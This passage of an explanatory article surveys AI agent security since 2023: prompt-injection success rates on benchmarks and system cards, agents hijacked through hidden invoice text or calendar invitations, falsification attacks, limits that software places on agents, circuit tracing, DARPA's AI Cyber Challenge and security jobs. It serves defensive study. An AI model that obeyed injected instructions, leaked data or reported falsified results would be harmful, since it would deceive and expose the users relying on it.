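Warnings in the prompt have also had modest effects. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with how an agent does its task, which are harder to notice than an order to drop the task and do something else. A prompt-based defense called Spotlight lowered the attacks' success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%. Against Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the rate was 17.4% without the defense and 17.5% with it.

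### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

The newest figures range from zero to well over half, largely because the tests differ. Independent researchers often attack models that have no added defenses. Examples are *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models on industrial documents. Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figures for Claude Opus 5 from the card Anthropic published on 24 July.

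| Source | What the attackers faced | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | Agents based on many models, no defenses | 19.6% on average |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Five models, no defenses, task-tampering attacks | 11.1% to 23.2%, depending on the model |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Industrial document tasks, 3,000 trials | 65.1% |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 writing code, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
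| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| VentureBeat | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| The Decoder | Opus 5 using a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Opus 5 on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but usually failed in the graphical interface if the attacker kept trying, so a single figure for a model means little. The graphical interface may be harder to defend because the instructions arrive on a screen, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

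Repeating an attack helps less than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and about 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks apparently succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

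Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, especially as OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and real attackers will try things the testers did not.

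Progress is also uneven across models. *INFUSE* found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The small model's lower rate may be partly because a weaker model sometimes follows the attacker's instructions but fails to complete the task. Anthropic's progress has been clearer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust to date on an outside injection benchmark. The company tested the model in the setup users get, in which some blocked requests go to an older model.

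Low attack success rates on a benchmark are less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents reading it obeyed, the attack would succeed in ten of them. Researchers also keep finding new ways to attack agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that shortly before Opus 5's release, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome.

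### Limiting what an agent may do after reading

The other approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Rich Harang of NVIDIA recommended this at Black Hat 2025. Wagenseil quotes his rule for outside material: "Once tainted, always untrusted." Bargury likewise called for "hard boundaries", limits that software enforces regardless of what an injection makes the model do.

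In his account of EchoLeak, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to material an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The invoice agent described earlier has to read outside emails and look up the company's orders, so its ability to send data out is the one to remove. Ordinary software could block the agent from contacting any outside address once it has opened a supplier's bill.

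Reddy and Gujral recommend several measures of this sort for Copilot, including access rules that depend on where a piece of text came from. An email from a stranger should not be able to direct a search through internal files. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. This is effective but makes Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks what a customer wants may need an answer based on the customer's email. An agent that does web research with confidential files open has the same problem, because it needs both the web and the files to do its job, and even a search query can leak data.

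Such limits also don't stop an attack that aims only to produce a false answer. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, falsification was the most successful type of attack for every task, succeeding 74% of the time in procurement and 97% in predictive maintenance, where the model uses a machine's records to predict when the machine will need repair. An agent with no internet access and no permission to change anything can still report that a failing pump is sound. To catch the false report, somebody has to check it against a source the attacker couldn't edit, such as a reading taken at the pump.

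## The call to security researchers and how it was received, 2023 to 2026

Markstedter told the Black Hat audience that dealing with these problems was their job. Gately quotes her as saying they had to understand the technology that was changing their systems and "find creative ways to break it". She expected threat models to change radically within a few years. She said anyone responsible for a product was "doing it wrong" if they ignored the risks of the models inside it.

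She also appealed to their self-interest. She said the industry had found good enough solutions to most problems that earlier technologies caused, but none for some of the new ones. Crouse quotes her as concluding, "There is a lot of money in creating those solutions."

Sven Cattell, who works on machine learning security, thought people exaggerated how new the problems were. In the abstract for his 2024 talk at BSidesLV, a smaller conference held in Las Vegas the same week as Black Hat, he dated the first documented vulnerability in a machine learning model to 2004 and complained about newcomers who didn't know the field's history. The abstract is reprinted in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*. He had a point, but attacks can now do more harm because an agent may act on a bad email that a fooled spam filter would only let through.

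### Ghidra for a model

Markstedter's most specific request was for tools. According to SC Media, she challenged the audience to build something for AI like Ghidra, IDA and Hex-Rays. Ghidra is a free reverse engineering program that the US National Security Agency released in 2019. IDA is its best-known commercial rival. The company Hex-Rays makes IDA, and IDA's decompiler is also called Hex-Rays.

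Suppose a researcher has copied the software out of a home router and wants to know how it checks passwords. The file is a long series of numbers. A disassembler translates them into assembly language, which it can do because Arm publishes the meaning of every instruction. A decompiler then turns the instructions into something close to the programmer's original code. The researcher searches for the message "wrong password", finds the function that displays it, and might read this nearby:

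```c
if (matches(input, stored_password) || matches(input, "service99"))
    log_in();
```

The second condition is a backdoor, because the router accepts "service99" from anybody. The decompiler can't recover the programmer's comments and often loses the names too, so the researcher has to guess what some parts are for. But the researcher can still find the condition, because a programmer wrote it and its logic survived the conversion into machine instructions.

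A language model's file consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The software that runs the model is fairly short and performs the same multiplications and additions whether the model is writing a poem or reading an invoice. A disassembler would translate that software correctly but reveal almost nothing about the model's behavior. If the invoice agent follows instructions in white text on a bill, the weights responsible also contribute to many unrelated abilities. A decompiler can't recover a rule for when the agent follows such instructions, because nobody wrote one.

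Access is another obstacle. Anyone can buy a router and copy its software, but OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its main ChatGPT models. Outside researchers can study the models that companies publish in full, but they depend on the companies for access to the rest.

### Circuit tracing and its limits

Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic published in March 2025, is one of the closest things to a decompiler for language models. The researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model's computation, with only a few of its units, called features, active at once. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas. The researchers then graph which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

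In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". Because a graph can look convincing and still be wrong, they tested this one by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers acknowledged the method's limits. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only part of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze, while an agent may read hundreds of pages before it makes a mistake. The second network may also reach the same answer as the model through different steps.

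A more basic difference from Ghidra is that a circuit graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas the decompiled password check shows what the router will do with every possible password. The graph is more like a record of a single run of a program than its source code, and Markstedter had asked for something much more general.

### Security teams and data scientists

In February 2024 Markstedter repeated her call at Perform, a conference run by the software-monitoring company Dynatrace. TechRadar quotes her as saying, "You can't find vulnerabilities in a system that you don't fully understand." She said that finding new attacks on AI takes knowledge of data science and a deep understanding of security, threat modeling and risk management. Few people have both, so she urged security teams and data scientists to work together.

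A shop's chatbot is an example of how this could help. The data scientist who built it knows it reads customer reviews before recommending a product. The security tester knows anyone can post a review under a false name. They have to combine these facts to see that a stranger can give the chatbot instructions in a review.

Her statement about vulnerabilities is too strong, though. Nassi and colleagues took over Gemini with calendar invitations, without a copy of the model. At Black Hat 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz described uploading malicious models to services that run AI for customers, including Hugging Face and Replicate. According to tl;dr sec, they broke through the services' internal boundaries and reached other customers' private data. They had to understand how the services handled a model file, but not what the weights meant.

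NVIDIA's Rich Harang, whose team had helped secure dozens of the company's language model applications, told the same conference that most of the risk specific to such applications came from the application as a whole, including the software around the model. Security researchers could therefore use many of their existing skills to find creative ways to break AI products. Understanding the model matters more for fixing them. Google could add a confirmation step to Gemini without knowing why the model followed instructions in an invitation, but it would need to know far more to remove the model's tendency to do so.

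### Reception

The audience laughed at the "troubled teenager" joke, and the reviews were warm. In the research firm Forrester's list of its analysts' favorite sessions (Forrester, 2023), Joseph Blankenship chose the keynote and a talk on how AI assistants can exploit people. Cocanower (2023), in *What Recent BlackHat USA Keynotes Can Tell Us About the Future*, called the keynote "fantastic". He was most scared by the thought of an AI worker installing malware while trying to solve a problem.

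Many people were also tired of the subject. Brumfield quotes Moss as saying in his introduction that he was "completely burned out" on AI and felt forced to talk about it. Forrester's analysts thought the fatigue was real but irrelevant because businesses would go on adopting AI. Vendors had moved from advertising generative AI products to demonstrating them, but the analysts saw few signs of real deployments and thought a well-written script could do most of what the better demonstrations did.

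This praise is weak evidence that the argument was good. Joseph Carson, who raised the question of least privilege for agents in his SC Media write-up, works for a company that sells access management. Cocanower runs a security company, and McClary, who reported Markstedter's view that jobs were safe for people willing to adapt, wrote for another. Channel Futures and TechRepublic had ties to Black Hat and a vendor. Black Hat had listed Markstedter on a review board as early as 2020. No critical review of the talk seems to have appeared.

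Not every reporter treated the keynote as the main event. SiliconANGLE's *Report from Black Hat* (2023), a long article about AI at the conference, quotes Moss's complaint about Zoom but doesn't mention Markstedter.

*Bracing for the AI-Driven Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow* (Smith, 2023) follows its summary of the keynote with nine recommendations for developers, such as tracking the origin of training data and isolating AI from the public internet. These are sensible, but they appear to be Smith's own, because the other reports of the talk don't include them. Smith also credits a warning about agents downloading malicious code to a "Sergienko", whom he never identifies, while Crouse attributes the same warning to Markstedter.

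### AI's share of conference talks

Black Hat had chosen its 2023 program before Markstedter spoke, so her keynote can't have prompted the AI talks in it. Nathan Hamiel, who helped review AI submissions for the conference, attributes that year's influx of proposals to the hype around language models (*Black Hat AI Track Submissions*, 2023). Many were simple overviews, and others described using a model for some task without saying how well it had worked. Many of the attendees Hamiel talked with were new to the subject, and most wanted something they could use in their jobs.

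The best count of later talks comes from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. It checked 2,295 talks from Black Hat, BSidesLV and DEF CON in 2025 and 2026 against the same list of 27 topics. The share that discussed AI rose by ten percentage points from 2025 to 2026. Keeping the list fixed was a good decision, because adding a category can make a trend appear where there is none.

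The result is still weaker evidence about Black Hat than it seems, because DEF CON supplied more than three-quarters of the 2025 talks and so dominates the combined figure. A talk could also count under several topics, including AI when a model was only one of the speaker's tools. Hamiel's rule for Black Hat's AI track was stricter. A talk about malware didn't belong there just because the researcher had used machine learning to analyze it.

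Semgrep had transcripts for about half of the 2025 talks but relied on titles and abstracts for 2026. Speakers know that AI attracts attention, so some of the rise may reflect how they advertised their talks. The company sponsored all three events and has a stake in the subject, though a rise of this size is plausible. Semgrep's count starts two years after the keynote and can't show whether Markstedter changed anyone's plans.

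Semgrep also searched for attack and defense language. The number of AI talks that leaned towards attack rose from 23 to 47, while the number that leaned towards defense fell from 19 to 17. The numbers are small and the method is rough, but the results fit the first part of Markstedter's request better than the second. Researchers were breaking AI systems, and using AI to break other things, faster than they were presenting solutions.

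Forrester (2026) reported that AI had crowded out mobile security, connected devices and critical infrastructure at that year's Black Hat. Semgrep found fewer talks at all three events on hardware and connected devices, the field in which Markstedter had built her career. The reduced coverage matters for AI security too, because AI agents work through ordinary computers and phones, and attackers can use flaws in those devices against them.

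### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge in the same session as the keynote, so it must have planned the contest independently. Contestants were to use AI to protect ordinary software. BizTech quotes Markstedter describing two kinds of security professional with AI skills: those who can find and block attacks on AI systems, and those who use AI to do their own work more efficiently. DARPA wanted to know how much of the second group's work a machine could do alone.

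In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain how the contest worked. Some of them are at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also had the organizers' records and every finalist's code. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

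Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Random changes work badly on a program such as a PDF reader, which rejects a file that doesn't look like a PDF. Six teams therefore had a model read the code and write a small script that produced suitable inputs. After finding a flaw, a system tried to patch it without breaking the program. Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving a flaw, with fewer points for slower answers.

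DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, and patched 43. DARPA says the systems patched 68% of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted and about 80% of the 54 found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. On average, each task cost about $152 and teams submitted patches in 45 minutes.

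In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. Better systems probably explain much of the improvement, but the organizers had also changed the rules and given teams more freedom over their computing. The final was in some respects easier than much real security work, because the systems had the source code and the organizers excluded five projects from scoring, since those projects lacked the test programs that fuzzing needs. An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, used binaries, the kind of program Markstedter works on.

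Human expertise also went into the systems. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, had its specialists break the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. It avoided the most powerful reasoning models, which was a good choice in 2025 but may not be now. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Semgrep treats Mythos as confirmation that a model can cut false alarms by proving that a flaw is real.

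### Jobs

Markstedter linked her call to learn to a forecast about jobs. Crouse quotes her as saying, "An AI might not replace you, but security professionals with AI skills can." She said she couldn't predict the future but expected the security industry to grow as it had after every major change in technology.

*Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The figures come from a consortium that Cisco founded with other technology companies. These companies sell AI products and benefit if employers think AI skills are essential, but the figures are based on actual advertisements.

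Whether the number of jobs is growing is less clear. The consortium found that demand for security staff rose 9.5% across the G7 in the same six months. In the United States, however, CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 job postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. Both findings could be right, because the periods overlap by only three months and the two groups classify jobs differently. CyberSN, a recruitment company, also counts postings rather than people employed, and companies can stop advertising jobs without dismissing staff.

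The figures for senior staff are also mixed. The consortium found that senior postings rose 65%, while *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports an especially large drop in leadership posts, such as chief information security officer. Companies might want more senior engineers and fewer executives, but the US decline is hard to reconcile with Markstedter's expectation of steady growth. The market had weakened before 2026. Forrester (2025) noted that the recruiting once common at Black Hat was "entirely missing" that year.

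*AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor Barracuda reported security job cuts linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher roles. This is evidence against the reassuring half of Markstedter's forecast, although the survey doesn't measure how many jobs each employer cut, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

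The distinction she drew is also hard to apply. If one analyst with AI tools can do the work of three, the other two lose their jobs both to AI and to a colleague with AI skills. Her advice to learn the tools makes sense for each of the three, but they can't all keep their jobs unless the amount of work grows.

The need for people with security skills may grow, because somebody has to check what AI produces. ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 63% were spending more time reviewing its output, and 89% said that an AI recommendation had led to an incorrect outcome at their organization. Most didn't think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills. SANS (2026), which sells security training, found that 60% of organizations thought their teams lacked the right skills. Both organizations make money when people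 seek qualifications, but the need for checking is plausible given how often models still make mistakes.

Beginners face the greatest difficulty. In the ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, although 53% also thought it was creating new ones. Junior postings grew by only 5.9% in the consortium's figures, and in a separate Cisco survey 49% of security leaders named experience with AI agents among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates. Many analysts learned what a real attack looks like by sorting routine alerts, a task AI is now taking over. Markstedter was advising people who already had that experience to add AI skills. Newcomers can learn to use the tools fairly quickly but need much longer to learn to recognize their errors.
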